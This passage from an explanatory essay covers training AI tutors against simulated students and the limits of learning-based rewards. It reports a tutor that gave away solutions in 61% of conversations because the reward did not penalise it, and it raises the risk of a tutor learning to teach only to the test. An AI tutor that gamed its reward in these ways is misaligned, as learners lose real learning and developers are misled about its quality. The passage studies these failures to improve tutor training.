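Even with this reward, which measured learning, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised its reward, but it didn't lower it either, because the simulated student lost nothing when the tutor did the work for it. Training therefore didn't discourage the habit. Macina and colleagues fixed this by penalizing the tutor whenever it gave away the solution or said something false.

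Training on a simulated student also doesn't reward a tutor for kindness, because the simulated student never gets discouraged or quits. Macina and colleagues report that their tutor kept the emotional weaknesses of the model it started from. It also stopped giving students independent work, probably because the benefits of that work appear only after the conversation ends. If encouragement helps real children mainly by keeping them working, that benefit would never show up in this kind of training.

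Better simulations of students may help. In *StudentSim* (2026), a chess tutor trained with a simulator built to behave like real students did better in a study with people than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Other gains in simulation have carried over less well to real students. Chang and colleagues trained a program to choose a tutor's teaching instructions, using a language model's score for how well each conversation taught. With simulated pupils, the program scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the tutor's usual instructions. With real pupils, it scored 0.565, compared with 0.569, and the pupils' results did not improve significantly.

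Rewards based on real people's learning would avoid these problems, but they cost far more than a thumbs-up. If one kind of reply raised later test scores by 0.02 standard deviations, detecting the effect would take about 39,000 learners per group. At $10 per test, evaluating that one kind of reply would cost nearly $800,000. The reward would also arrive a week late, and a tutor trained on it might learn to teach only what the test covers.

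Tests that learners take without the assistant are better suited to choosing between a few versions of it than to scoring each reply. A developer could train on signals that are easier to collect, including approval, and run a trial with these tests before each major release. If approval rises from one release to the next but test scores don't, the developer should give approval less weight in training.
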